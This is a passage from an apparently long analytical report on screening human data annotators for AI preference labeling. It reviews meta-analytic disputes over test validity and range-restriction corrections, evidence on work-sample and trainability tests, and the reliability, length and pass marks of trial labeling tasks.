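The best-known application is the 1998 figure for cognitive ability, which came from Hunter's 1983 analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery. The US Employment Service had tried out the battery on workers in hundreds of jobs. The average observed correlation in jobs of medium complexity was 0.28, and dividing by √0.60 gives 0.36. Hunter put U at 1.5, so the top of the formula is 1.5 × 0.36, or 0.54, and the bottom is √(1 + 0.13 × 1.25), or 1.08, which gives about 0.50. Hunter published 0.51, a difference that rounding could explain. Together, the two corrections nearly doubled the observed correlation.

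Neither side disputes the formula. They disagree about the value of U.

### Studies of current employees

To find U, a researcher needs the scores of all applicants, including those the employer rejected. A predictive study collects these scores by testing applicants, and later measures the performance of those hired. A concurrent study tests people who already have the job and collects their performance ratings at about the same time, so it has no applicant scores. Concurrent studies are quicker and make up about 80% of the total and 98% of the work-sample studies.

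Meta-analysts usually took U from the few predictive studies that reported it and applied it to all the others. Sackett and colleagues objected that predictive and concurrent studies differ greatly in how much restriction they contain. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of the test scores falls to 0.60 of its original size, so U is 1/0.60, or 1.67. If the employer instead hires the top half on an interview and a researcher tests the employees afterward, the range of test scores is narrowed only to the extent that interview and test scores are correlated. The highest correlations that Sackett and colleagues found between different kinds of hiring method were about 0.5. At that correlation, hiring on the interview removes 0.5² × (1 − 0.60²), or 16%, of the variance in test scores, so the standard deviation falls only to 0.92 and U is 1.09.

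Applying the same U to every study can overstate a test's validity, as this invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 studies of a test whose validity among applicants is always 0.40, ignoring criterion error. In 20 predictive studies with a U of 1.5, the correlation among those hired will be about 0.28. In 80 concurrent studies with no range restriction, it will be 0.40, so the average across all 100 is 0.38. Correcting that average with a U of 1.5 gives 0.52, whereas correcting only the 20 predictive studies gives the true value of 0.40.

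Some meta-analysts had no data on U, so they assumed values for it. One analysis of interviews assumed that employers had hired about 50% of applicants in the predictive studies but only 5% in the concurrent studies, which raised its estimate for structured interviews from 0.49 to 0.70. An analysis of job knowledge tests used a distribution of U from an earlier paper, where it was a made-up example to illustrate a method.

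Sackett and colleagues corrected for range restriction only where they found a sound basis for U. Elsewhere they left the correlation uncorrected and accepted that it might be somewhat low, a rule they call conservative estimation. They dropped Hunter's correction for cognitive ability because employers in those studies had never used the test scores to hire anyone. A U of 1.5 would mean that employers had chosen people by another method that correlated at least 0.80 with the test. A later group of 264 similar studies had a U of only 1.06, which would give 0.38 instead of 0.50 in the worked example.

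### The case for a larger correction

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) replied in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* that current employees are often a restricted group too. Employers periodically recheck tests they already use, so some people in concurrent studies got their jobs through the test being studied. Companies also dismiss weak performers and promote strong ones, and workers drift toward jobs that suit their abilities. The test's manual reports a standard deviation for every sample, and Ones and Viswesvaran object that Sackett and colleagues passed over this evidence for a theory about how employers hire. They recommend estimates for cognitive ability from 0.39 in unskilled jobs to 0.74 in professional and managerial jobs, with the 0.74 based on an observed correlation of 0.32.

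Another serious objection is that predictive and concurrent studies of ability tests find similar validities. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) cites large meta-analyses from 1980 and 1984 that found this. In the invented example, the predictive studies showed 0.28 and the concurrent ones 0.40. If real studies show no such gap, range restriction may be about equal in both.

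Similar validities can have other causes, though. In the Employment Service program, employers didn't see the scores in either kind of study, so there was no reason to expect a gap. In other studies, employees who take a test for research may not try as hard as applicants, who have a job at stake. That could reduce the correlations in concurrent studies enough to hide a difference in restriction.

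In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) questioned the figure of 0.5. They think the relevant correlation is between the test and the employer's overall judgment of an applicant's suitability, and that it could plausibly reach 0.90. They add that accepting 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. With a correlation of 0.90 and 30% of applicants accepted, U would be about 1.6. Sackett and colleagues agree that restriction matters under such conditions but doubt that the average study meets them. They also say that the correlation is generally unknown, so on this point both sides are arguing from what seems plausible.

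When applicant data are missing, Oh and colleagues propose taking the spread of scores among job applicants nationally and reducing it by about 10%, because the applicants for any one job are a little more alike. Applying that reduction to Hunter's figure lowers U from 1.5 to about 1.34 and the validity from 0.50 to 0.46. This is only a rough check, because Hunter's baseline was a pool of employees from many jobs.

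The revision is well supported where the old value of U was an assumption, as it was for interviews and job knowledge tests. It is less settled for cognitive ability. Sackett and colleagues get at most 0.36 when they make every choice to favor a higher estimate, while their critics' methods give 0.46 or more.

### Comparing one method with another

Bobko, Roth and colleagues argue in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (2025) that the ranking of methods may not be defensible even if each revised figure is. Some of the figures include a correction for range restriction and others don't, so a difference between two methods may come from the correction. The revised estimates for cognitive ability and for integrity tests, which ask about honesty and dependability, are both 0.31, but only the one for integrity tests includes the correction.

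How much this matters depends on how much range restriction differs between methods. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard deviation among employees is typically about 70% of that among applicants for ability tests and about 90% for personality measures. With those figures, the formula raises the validity of cognitive ability tests from 0.31 to 0.42, level with structured interviews. Conscientiousness, a personality trait with a revised validity of 0.21, rises only to 0.23. Sackett and colleagues assumed the same modest restriction for nearly every method and found that the order hardly changed, but this doesn't address the objection that restriction differs between methods.

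Bobko and colleagues also object to ranking traits alongside methods. Cognitive ability is a trait, while an interview is a method that an employer can use to ask about chemistry, teamwork or anything else. The 0.42 for structured interviews is an average over whatever employers chose to ask, so a company that adopts the format but chooses its questions badly has no reason to expect that result. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence*, a 2023 commentary, draws the same distinction. Bobko and colleagues' alternative, considered estimation, would treat range restriction the same way for every predictor, report methods separately according to what they measure, and show how the results change under different assumptions.

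Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) responded in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that their critics had applied the term "conservative estimation" too broadly, to every choice in the 2022 article. They say the term has a narrow meaning and that most of the objections are unrelated to it. Their response is fair on the objection about traits and methods, since interviews would vary in content no matter how one corrected the figures. It is less convincing on the objection about mixing corrected and uncorrected values, because that mixture results directly from correcting only where data exist.

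A direct comparison avoids some of these problems by giving two tests to the same people and using the same measure of performance for both. Separate meta-analyses had put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51 and of assessment centers at 0.37. In a direct comparison described in the 2022 article, assessment centers reached 0.44 and cognitive ability tests 0.22. In the separate analyses, the ability studies had measured almost entirely how well people did their tasks, while the assessment center studies had measured performance more broadly.

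Later work has mostly moved further from the 1998 findings. A 2022 analysis of studies since 2000 estimated the validity of cognitive ability tests at only 0.23, though Ones and Viswesvaran also dispute that figure. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) found that employers who combine several methods generally lose little or no validity by leaving out ability tests. That analysis uses the revised validities, so it doesn't independently support the revision.

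### The spread around each average

A hiring method's validity can vary widely between workplaces. The 1998 summary gave only average validities, but Sackett and colleagues also report a standard deviation for each method, after removing the variation they would expect from small samples. The 80% credibility interval extends 1.28 of these standard deviations on either side of the average. It shows how much validity differs between workplaces, whereas a confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average. For structured interviews, with an average of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.19, the credibility interval runs from 0.18 to 0.66. For work samples, it runs from about 0.21 to 0.45.

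A cautious employer might therefore prefer a method with a slightly lower average and a better worst case. Biographical questionnaires average 0.38, a little below structured interviews, but their lower value is 0.26, compared with 0.18 for structured interviews. However, the employer must first collect data from a large group of workers to find out which answers predict performance.

Some of the spread comes from differences in quality, such as whether a company trains its interviewers. Some comes from the performance measure, because many studies never explain what "overall performance" included. Some is unexplained. For example, the 0.31 for integrity tests is the average of two meta-analyses of about 7,000 people each, with results of 0.44 and 0.18. Researchers who tried to reconcile them could not find the reason for the difference. An employer planning to use an integrity test would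 learn more from the two separate results than from their average.

Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, calls the use of corrected validities for selection "a dubious practice". According to *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, he reasons that range restriction exists in the real world, so a corrected figure describes a situation no employer is in. But an employer deciding whether to adopt a test faces the full range of applicants, and the correlation between scores and performance among people already hired would understate how well the test predicts performance across that range. In the same reply, Sackett and colleagues recommend treating the average validities as "a road map" to promising methods, not as an estimate for any particular workplace.

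### Estimating the validity of an annotator screen

These figures are only a starting point for hiring annotators. A developer planning a trial task might begin with the work-sample validity of 0.33 and expect a validity between 0.2 and 0.45. The real uncertainty is wider, because that interval describes ordinary jobs in which supervisors rate performance, while annotators are more likely to be judged by an agreement rate. The validity could exceed 0.45 if the same researchers write the answers for both the trial and the later gold items, since both would then reward annotators who share those researchers' tastes. The 0.42 for structured interviews is a weaker guide to Mercor's AI interviewer, because Sackett and colleagues did not review studies of automated video interviews.

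A developer can improve on the borrowed figure by running its own study, but it then has to make both corrections itself. The first step is to find out how reliable the agreement rates are. Suppose annotators' long-run agreement rates average 77%, the figure from OpenAI's summarization study, with a guessed standard deviation of five percentage points. If each annotator labels 50 gold items, chance will typically shift a score by about six points either way. The reliability is then about 0.42, and a screen with a true validity of 0.33 will show a correlation of only 0.21. With 200 gold items per annotator, the reliability rises to about 0.74 and the correlation to 0.28. The developer can check the reliability by comparing each annotator's scores on two separate sets of gold items.

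Range restriction is harder to deal with. Most of the concurrent studies in the dispute used tests that had played no part in hiring the employees who took them. But when a developer compares entry scores with later work among only the annotators it admitted, the screen itself has narrowed the range of scores. At Peking University, where about 35% of candidates got through, U would be about 1.86 if the trial task alone had decided who was admitted. The formula would then correct an observed correlation of 0.17 to about 0.31. With only 70 annotators, however, the 95% confidence interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.07 to 0.39. The correction removes the bias but widens the interval to between −0.13 and 0.62, so the developer still can't tell whether the screen is useless or excellent.

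A developer also can't always work out U from its acceptance rate. Sackett and colleagues warn that this works only if a single test decided who was accepted, and suppliers such as Mercor also look at résumés and background checks. Meta set separate pass marks on several tests, and Oh and colleagues note that the usual formulas don't directly apply to selection in stages.

Planning for the problem in advance is much easier. A developer should keep the scores of everyone who takes the screen, including those it rejects, so that it can calculate U directly. Sackett and colleagues suggest trying out a new test on both current employees and a group of applicants, without using the applicants' scores to decide whom to hire. This works less well if the new test closely resembles the old one, as a rewritten trial task would, because the old screen has already narrowed the range of scores among current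 annotators.

A developer hiring annotators could also pay some of the applicants it would normally reject to label a few hundred gold items, and leave their labels out of the training data. This would give it later performance data for people across the whole range of scores, and would cost a few days' wages for each of these applicants. Most employers don't have this option. An airline, for example, can't hire pilots who failed its tests just to see how they perform.

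## Why work-sample tests predict, and when they fail

If a developer runs such a study and finds that scores on its trial task predict later agreement rates, it still has to work out why. The high scorers may be better judges of answers, or they may have done similar work for another company. The trial and the later check may also just share an answer key. Psychologists have argued over explanations like these for work-sample tests in ordinary jobs since the late 1960s.

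### Signs and samples

Early selection psychologists generally believed that a hiring test should differ from the job. They tested for traits such as mechanical aptitude and assumed that people with more of the trait would perform better. Organizations already used work samples, but mostly to certify that people had learned a skill, according to Pajo's 1987 Massey University thesis, *Trainability Assessments and Work Samples*.

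In 1968 the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell argued that employers should collect samples of the behavior a job requires, rather than use tests only as signs of a predisposition. A good score on a vocabulary test is a sign that an applicant for annotation work might read closely. If the applicant compares two long answers, one of which contains a wrong date, the employer gets a sample of close reading. According to *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991), a review published by the US National Research Council, Wernimont and Campbell recommended that employers search the applicant's work history for specific examples of the required behavior, and give a work sample or simulation if there are none.

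Work samples predict better partly because they measure a skill directly instead of through something correlated with it. Suppose a vocabulary test correlates 0.7 with close reading, and close reading correlates 0.5 with job performance. If the test is related to job performance only through close reading, its validity is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. A test that measured close reading directly and without error would have a validity of 0.5. Real tests fall short of that because luck affects anyone's performance on a short sample of reading.

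Asher and Sciarrino developed the idea in 1974 under the name "point-to-point correspondence". They theorized that a test predicts better the more elements it shares with the job, so a miniature replica of the work should predict better than a test of any single ability. Campion's 1972 study of maintenance mechanics fits this theory well. The mechanics installed pulleys, repaired a gearbox, aligned a motor and fitted a sprocket to a shaft while an examiner scored each step. Their scores correlated with supervisors' ratings of their work, while none of the paper tests they took showed a statistically significant correlation.

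### Other explanations for the same correlation

Asher and Sciarrino thought shared elements were only one possible explanation. A realistic task also lets abilities combine as they do on the job. An annotator who reads very well but stops after the first paragraph will miss an error in the last one. Adding a reading score to a patience score can hide this problem, because a high score on one makes up for a low score on the other. A realistic task also shows how people work, such as whether they look up a doubtful claim before choosing.

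Those explanations are good news for the employer, but a work sample may also just identify people who have done the job before, and their lead may disappear once beginners catch up. Someone who has labeled data for another supplier will probably recognize the usual rules about length and tone, and could score higher than a newcomer who would have been the better annotator within a month.

Motivation may matter too. In 1976, Gordon and Kleiman gave three classes of police recruits a general intelligence test and a work sample based on academy material. The work sample's correlation with the recruits' total training grades ranged from 0.52 to 0.72. The intelligence test's correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 and was significant in only one class. Gordon and Kleiman suggested that recruits try harder on a test that looks like police work, especially if they want to be police officers. But the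 recruits took the work sample about two weeks into the course, and it tested subjects the course covered, so it may have worked much like an early exam.

A developer could fairly easily check whether experience explains the trial task's validity by asking applicants about earlier annotation work and calculating validity separately for complete beginners. The effect of motivation is harder to isolate, because applicants who badly want the work may try harder both on the trial and afterward.

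### What Roth, Bobko and McFarland found

The work-sample figures in the revised rankings, an observed correlation of 0.26 and a corrected validity of 0.33, come from *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005). Roth and his colleagues counted a standardized test as a work sample only if its tasks were physically or psychologically similar to those on the job and experts in the occupation had helped develop the scoring. They excluded written tests of job knowledge and tests in which people said what they would do in a situation.

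Describing the work and doing it differ much less for an annotator than for a mechanic, because an annotator's job consists of reading answers on a screen and choosing one. An online test that has candidates rank answers, as Meta's 31-question test did, can therefore be a work sample.

Roth and colleagues also left out studies whose methods inflate correlations. Some earlier researchers had compared only the top third of people with the bottom third. Dropping the middle third spreads out the scores and would turn a true correlation of 0.26 into about 0.31. Asher and Sciarrino's 1974 review, which later estimates drew on, included such studies, as well as tests that were not really work samples.

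Among the remaining studies, those published after 1982 gave a corrected figure of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for older ones. Results were nearly the same for supervisors' ratings and objective measures.

Work-sample scores also correlated 0.32 with general cognitive ability. The true correlation is probably higher, since military studies that corrected for range restriction suggested 0.48. A work sample is therefore partly a sign of ability as well as a sample of the work, because people who reason well tend to do well on it. Adding a work sample to an ability test raised validity by only 0.06. With the revised validity of 0.31 for ability tests, the gain is about 0.08 if the two tests correlate 0.32 and 0.06 if they correlate 0.48. This is a modest gain for a test that an employer has to build separately for each job, though a developer that already has labeling items can build one cheaply.

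The biggest weakness in this evidence is that only one of the correlations came from job applicants. The other studies tested current employees, who had already learned the job. A welder's score after five years reflects what he learned in that time. It gives little evidence of whether the same test would have picked him out before he started, which is what an employer hiring beginners needs to know.

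### When the same person judges the test and the job

In some studies, the person who rated an employee's job performance had also given the work-sample test or knew the score. This contaminates the criterion. A supervisor may remember an employee's good test performance when filling in the annual rating, or may be generous on both because they already like the employee. Roth and colleagues excluded these studies from their main estimate and separately analyzed six such correlations, which averaged 0.69.

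In a simple model, if the uncontaminated correlation is 0.26 and the judge's general impression of the person affects both scores equally, that impression would have to account for about 58% of the variation in each score to raise the correlation to 0.69. Six correlations are too few to take the 58% literally, particularly since some concerned success in training instead of job performance. But an employer who sees a validity of 0.7 should ask who did the scoring.

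This problem can also arise in annotation. If a project manager grades applicants' written explanations and later reviews the same people's batches, the grades will tend to agree even if the trial doesn't predict the quality of their work. Hiding names and entry scores from reviewers would prevent most of the problem.

### Manual and verbal tasks

Preference labeling is verbal work, and early evidence suggested that verbal work samples predicted job performance less well than manual ones. Smith reports that in Asher and Sciarrino's review, 70% of the correlations between manual samples and job performance were 0.40 or higher, compared with 41% for verbal samples. Verbal samples did better at predicting success in training, with 65% of correlations at that level, compared with 47% for manual samples.

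Counting correlations above a cutoff gives a study of 20 people as much weight as a study of 500, and small studies are more likely to produce extreme results by chance. Pajo weighted each result by sample size and used narrower categories. The table gives his averages before any correction. He left one unusually large study out of the job-performance figures for group discussion and individual decisions.

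| Kind of test | Correlation with job performance | Correlation with success in training |
|---|---|---|
| Manual task | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Individual decisions, such as working through a manager's in-tray | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Group discussion | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Written test of job knowledge | 0.29 | 0.42 |

On these figures, manual samples have no advantage. Pajo counted job knowledge tests as work samples, and his studies varied widely within most categories, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does weaken the argument that annotator tests will predict poorly because the work is verbal. The category most like annotation is individual decisions, where the average of 0.24 is close to the overall figure that Roth and colleagues later found.

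Manual work samples can fail to predict performance at all. In 1971, Inskeep reported on three tests for sewing-machine operators in shirt-making. The operators lined up pieces of cloth and clipped them to a board, threaded ten needles, and sewed along a pattern on a slowed-down machine. These motions were almost identical to parts of the job, but the correlations between test times and the operators' earnings, which depended on how many pieces they finished, were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08. The negative correlations mean that faster operators earned more, but the effect was negligible.

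Range restriction probably can't explain this. Even if the spread of scores had been 1.5 times as wide among applicants, the largest of the three correlations would rise only from 0.08 to 0.12. Inskeep gave no reason for the result, but Smith suspects that earnings were a poor criterion. Earnings under piece rates can depend on which garments an operator gets, how often the machine breaks down, and how much the operator wants to earn that week. Another possible explanation is that saving a few seconds on one motion matters little over a full day. Earnings would be a similarly poor criterion for annotators paid per comparison.

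### Tests that teach first

Another study of sewing machinists had a very different result. In 1970, Downs, a British psychologist, developed a test for a children's clothing factory that chose trainees with a form board and a pin board. Her test predicted who would succeed in training, but neither board did, and the company dropped the boards immediately. Her criterion was success at the end of training instead of earnings, which may explain much of the difference from Inskeep's result. Another difference is that her test began with a lesson.

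Selection researchers call this a trainability test. An instructor follows a fixed script to teach the applicant a short piece of the job, and the applicant can ask questions. The applicant then does the task alone while the instructor records errors on a checklist and rates how well the person is likely to do in training. Pajo says the test usually takes 20 to 30 minutes. He adds that the task must be hard enough for applicants to make visible mistakes but should require only skills the lesson has covered.

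Robertson and Downs reviewed 16 studies of these tests in 1979. Of 24 correlations, 20 were statistically significant and 10 were above 0.50. Most were correlations with success in training, so they don't establish how well the tests predict later work. In 1980, Robertson and Mindel tried the tests in six trades, and only three predicted performance after three weeks of training.

Reilly and Manese tested a more ambitious version in 1979. Telephone repairers had to complete a self-paced course on electronic switching that took about six months and cost an average of $25,000 per trainee. Reilly and Manese condensed it into a minicourse of 40 to 60 hours, with seven lessons and a final test. People who scored higher on the minicourse finished the full course sooner, as did people who completed the minicourse faster. The minicourse took about 5% as long as the full course, which would be 20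 to 30 minutes for a developer that spends one day training new annotators.

QIC-WD's *Work Sample Tests* (2020), a guide for child welfare agencies, draws on a 1989 meta-analysis by Robertson and Downs. The guide recommends ordinary work samples for applicants who already have the skills, and trainability tests for those without experience. A test should not cover anything new employees will learn in training unless it includes teaching.

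Many new annotators are beginners at labeling, even if they are experienced lawyers or journalists. Testing them on guidelines they have never seen mostly shows whether their instincts match the developer's. In a trainability test, applicants might instead learn one rule, such as how to compare a confident answer that contains an unsupported claim with a cautious answer that is correct. They would ask questions about the rule, then apply it to new pairs of answers on their own. A retired pharmacist who prefers blunt answers might fail the first kind of test and pass the second.

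Work-sample tests may predict performance less well the longer someone has been in a job. In 1975 Siegel and Bergman taught short practical tasks to 99 US Navy recruits who had failed the written test for machinist's school. After nine months at sea, scores on those tasks predicted five of seven measures of performance better than the Navy's written tests did. After 18 months the written tests were clearly better. Only 54 recruits were available for the first follow-up and 34 for the second, so the reversal could be partly chance, but a larger study by Siegel in 1983 also found better prediction at nine months than at 18. Siegel and Bergman thought that specific skills help people start a job, while general abilities matter more later. If so, a test built around one labeling guideline might predict performance poorly after the guideline has changed several times.

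Trainability tests also affect who takes the job. Between 1973 and 1975, British sewing factories invited every applicant to start work, whatever their grade on the test. About 91% of applicants with an A accepted, compared with 55% with a D and 23% with an E. Taking the test helps applicants judge whether they would like the work. But it also makes it harder for a developer to validate its screen by hiring some low scorers, because they may drop out on their own and narrow the range of scores again.

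### A test that repeats the criterion

Robertson and Kandola, who reviewed some 60 work samples in 1982, warned against making a test too similar to the measure of performance, although point-to-point theory seems to recommend making them as similar as possible. In some of the studies they reviewed, the performance measure was itself a work sample, usually a longer version of the hiring test. For manual tests, the median correlation was 0.49 in these studies and 0.39 overall. For tests of individual decisions, it was 0.75 when the measure was performance in an assessment center and 0.28 overall.

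Robertson and Kandola argued that such figures are closer to reliability than to validity. The figures show that people perform similarly on two versions of the same test, but not that either version reflects success on the job. In a 1977 laboratory study, students built a 40-piece model from a construction set and built it again nine weeks later. Their scores on the two attempts correlated 0.86, which shows only that the test gave consistent results.

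Pajo randomly assigned typing students to a work sample or a trainability test and compared their scores with their grades on a later class exam. The work-sample grade correlated 0.71 with the exam. The trainability test correlated 0.55 when scored by errors and 0.42 when scored by the tutors' ratings. With about 40 students in each group, the differences were not statistically significant, but they were contrary to his expectations. One reason was that both the work sample and the exam required students to type and correct a passage. The trainability test also covered posture and touch-typing technique, which the tutors considered important but the exam did not measure. The tutors' inexperience with trainability tests may also have contributed.

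For this reason, the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) puts the criterion first. The conclusions we can draw from a validity study depend mainly on whether the criterion is sound, and secondarily on the size of the correlation.

A trial task scored the same way as later gold items fits the case Robertson and Kandola described. Suppose a developer takes 50 gold items from a pool for the trial and 200 more from the same pool to check annotators' later work. Under the earlier assumptions about how much annotators differ, the two scores have reliabilities of about 0.42 and 0.74. If each person's underlying agreement rate stays the same and everyone is admitted, the expected correlation is the square root of 0.42 × 0.74, or about 0.56. That is higher than the validity of any hiring method in the revised rankings. The correlation would be just as high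 if the answer key contained many mistakes, as long as they followed the same pattern in both sets.

This consistency is useful when a project wants annotators to reproduce the researchers' judgment. For medical or legal questions, the developer needs a criterion that doesn't depend on the same answer key. It could have specialists who never saw the trial determine the answers to a few hundred later items, citing a source for each factual claim. If trial scores correlate 0.5 with annotators' accuracy on the team's gold items but only 0.1 with their accuracy against the specialists' medical answers, the trial has been selecting people for agreement with the researchers rather than for medical accuracy.

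## Trial labeling tasks: content, length and pass mark

A trial task can test the right skill and still misjudge many applicants, because a few dozen items give only a rough measure of anyone's judgment. AI developers seldom explain how they choose the items, how many they include or how they set the pass mark. Most of the published detail comes from researchers who recruit workers on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually for simpler work than comparing chatbot answers.

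### Choosing items and writing the key

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had people compare chatbot answers to check language models' judgments against human ones. They wrote ten qualification examples based on their guidelines, and 21 people who scored above 80% went on to do the labeling. Ten examples can cover only a few rules. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021), in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, advise covering the different kinds of question in the task and making the test hard enough that nobody can pass without fully understanding the instructions. A developer could cover the different kinds of question by sampling real items in proportion to the work. If a third of the work is comparing computer code, ten of 30 trial items would be code comparisons.

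A good argument for using clear cases is that someone who picks the worse answer on one probably wasn't reading. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend gold items that have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary work. In their experiments on Prolific, these items revealed annotators' behavior better than hidden instructions to select a particular answer, a common check in surveys.

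But their aim was to monitor the effort of people already at work. A trial made up only of clear cases can't rank careful applicants. Suppose two applicants each get 97% of clear pairs right, but on difficult medical pairs one gets 75% right and the other 60%. Both should score about 29 on a trial of 30 clear pairs, but on 30 difficult pairs the first would average 22.5 and the second 18.

Difficult items need a more reliable answer key. Suppose researchers split 84 to 16 on every pair of summaries, as they may have in OpenAI's summarization study. An applicant who always chose the answer most researchers preferred would score 84% against a key set by one researcher, 93% if three researchers voted on each answer, and 97% if five did.

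Voting doesn't help when nobody has a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. It suggests asking people to rate items twice to find the unstable ones. Researchers writing an answer key could also rate each item twice and drop any on which they change their minds.

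This could easily leave only the clear cases again, unless the designer looks for items that are hard but unambiguous. For example, an answer might contain a wrong drug dose that takes five minutes to check in a reference book. Many applicants will miss the error, but anyone who checks the dose will agree that it is wrong.

Researchers building a collection of Thai emotional speech added three questions to their entry test that asked which of two recordings better expressed an emotion (*THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus*, 2025). Judgments were inconsistent and scores fell, which the team attributed to the subjectivity of comparisons, so it removed the questions. A developer hiring preference annotators can't leave comparisons out of its test, because the whole job consists of them.

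### Feedback and second attempts

Telling applicants which answers they got wrong, and why, turns the trial into a trainability test. *POQue* (2022), a study of how people understand everyday events, used no qualification test because one could exclude capable workers who misunderstood the task at first. Instead, the researchers gave workers feedback on their work and kept those who improved.

Other teams combine teaching with selection. For *Cicero* (2018), a system in which crowd workers argue about each other's answers, applicants studied one concept at a time, answered a question and received feedback. Those who did poorly on the quiz could repeat the training a limited number of times. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) describes a recruitment task about how parts of a text relate to each other, which also gave immediate feedback. The pass mark was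 only 50% accuracy, but the researchers kept monitoring workers and adjusted their access to the work according to performance.

Applicants can also learn the wrong rule from feedback. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites evidence that the particular examples used in training can bias workers. If the shorter answer happens to be better in all three practice pairs, some applicants will learn to pick short answers. The practice pairs should therefore include exceptions to such patterns, and the score should come from new pairs that applicants judge after the lesson.

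Allowing repeated attempts makes the pass mark less selective. An applicant who gets 75% of items right in the long run has a 53% chance of scoring at least 8 out of 10. With three attempts on fresh items, the chance of passing at least once is 89%, even if the applicant learns nothing in between. Someone who flips a coin on every pair has about a 5% chance of passing with one attempt and 15% with three.

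### How many items a trial needs

An applicant's true agreement rate is the share of items they would get right on an endless trial. Suppose these rates average 75% among applicants, with a standard deviation of six percentage points. The average is slightly lower and the spread wider than the earlier example assumed for working annotators, because applicants haven't been screened yet.

Luck adds its own spread. On 30 items, chance typically moves a score by about eight points, more than the typical difference between applicants. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences:

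reliability = 0.06² / (0.06² + 0.184/n)

Here n is the number of items, and 0.184 is the average variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. A score's correlation with the true rate cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability.

| Items | Reliability | Correlation with the true agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 300 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

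Scores on a 30-item trial therefore can't correlate more than about 0.61 with the quality the trial is meant to measure, even if the later work is exactly like the trial. These figures are slightly pessimistic if everyone takes the same items, because an unusually hard item then lowers all applicants' scores equally.

The six-point spread is an assumption, and measured spreads in other crowd work are both smaller and larger. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) covers long-serving Mechanical Turk workers who checked questions and answers about images. At the start, these workers agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014) reports a spread of 7.8 points among workers who had marked disease names in more than ten abstracts, on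 an accuracy score that counts both missed names and false ones. If the average stays at 75%, a 30-item trial has a reliability of 0.17 with the first spread and 0.50 with the second. Both groups had already passed some kind of screen, so the spread among new applicants could well be larger.

Hata and colleagues also found that individual workers' accuracy changed by only about three percentage points on average between the start and end of their work, over periods of up to nine months. This supports treating a person's true rate as fairly stable, at least on repetitive tasks. The average quality of a worker's first five tasks predicted the quality of the last tenth of that worker's tasks with an average error of 3.4 points, but this is limited evidence for very short trials. Five image-checking tasks contained 250 judgments, and the workers differed little from one another. Guessing the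 group average for everyone would have missed by only about three points on image checking, and by about five on a second task, writing questions about images.

If a comparison takes three minutes and applicants earn $15 an hour, the rate Jung and colleagues paid, a 30-item trial costs $22.50 per applicant and a 300-item trial costs $225. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied a similar trade-off in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, where workers estimated quantities such as prices. Extra control questions measure workers better but leave less time for useful work. A developer can reduce the cost by giving every applicant a short trial, then mixing many gold items into the first weeks of paid work for those who pass.

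### Where the pass mark falls

To pass Meta's test of judgment for Llama 2, candidates had to agree with Meta's team on at least 27 of 31 questions. Chalkidis cautions that Meta's account doesn't establish whether the people who labeled preferences took these tests, but the rule is still a good example. If each question is an independent draw, a candidate's chance of passing depends on their true rate of agreement as follows.

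| True agreement rate | Chance of at least 27 out of 31 |
|---|---|
| 75% | 8% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 81% |

With a pass mark of 87%, about one in five applicants with a true rate of 90% would fail, as would half of those with a true rate of 85%. If applicants were distributed as in the last example, about 14% would pass. The true rates of those who passed would average about 81%, well below the pass mark, because many of them would have passed by luck. A 300-item trial that admitted the same share of applicants would raise that average to about 84%.

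Retesting people who just missed the mark would help. If everyone who scored 23 to 26 took another 31 questions with the same pass mark, the chance of getting in would rise from 49% to 73% for an applicant with a true rate of 85%, but only from 8% to 13% for one at 75%.

On a short test, raising the pass mark by one item can greatly reduce the chance of passing. *SafeTutors* (2026), which tests AI tutors for harmful teaching, used ten-item trials. It required at least 8 correct answers from students and PhD-level annotators, but more than 8 from crowd workers. Someone with a true accuracy of 75% would have a 53% chance of meeting the first pass mark and a 24% chance of meeting the second. Of the 33 crowd workers, 24 passed, so most of them probably found the items fairly easy. They only had to confirm or reject a risk category already attached to each tutoring conversation.

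A pass mark may also exclude nobody. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) required annotators of Bangladeshi social media comments to reach a kappa of 0.65, and all 14 passed, scoring between 0.66 and 0.81. Preparing for the test may still have improved their work.

Even a short trial is good at catching people who don't read the pairs. Someone who guessed on every pair would score 27 or more out of 31 fewer than two times in 100,000. Distinguishing a good judge from a fairly good one is much harder. A developer that wants to do so should lengthen the trial or treat scores near the pass mark as ties.

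### What agreement with an expert can reveal

Many screens compare an applicant's labels with an expert's and accept those above some average. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues proved that this simple rule is the best possible under certain conditions. Averaged over all items, their earlier formula for the chance of agreeing with the expert becomes

(1 + cη) / 2

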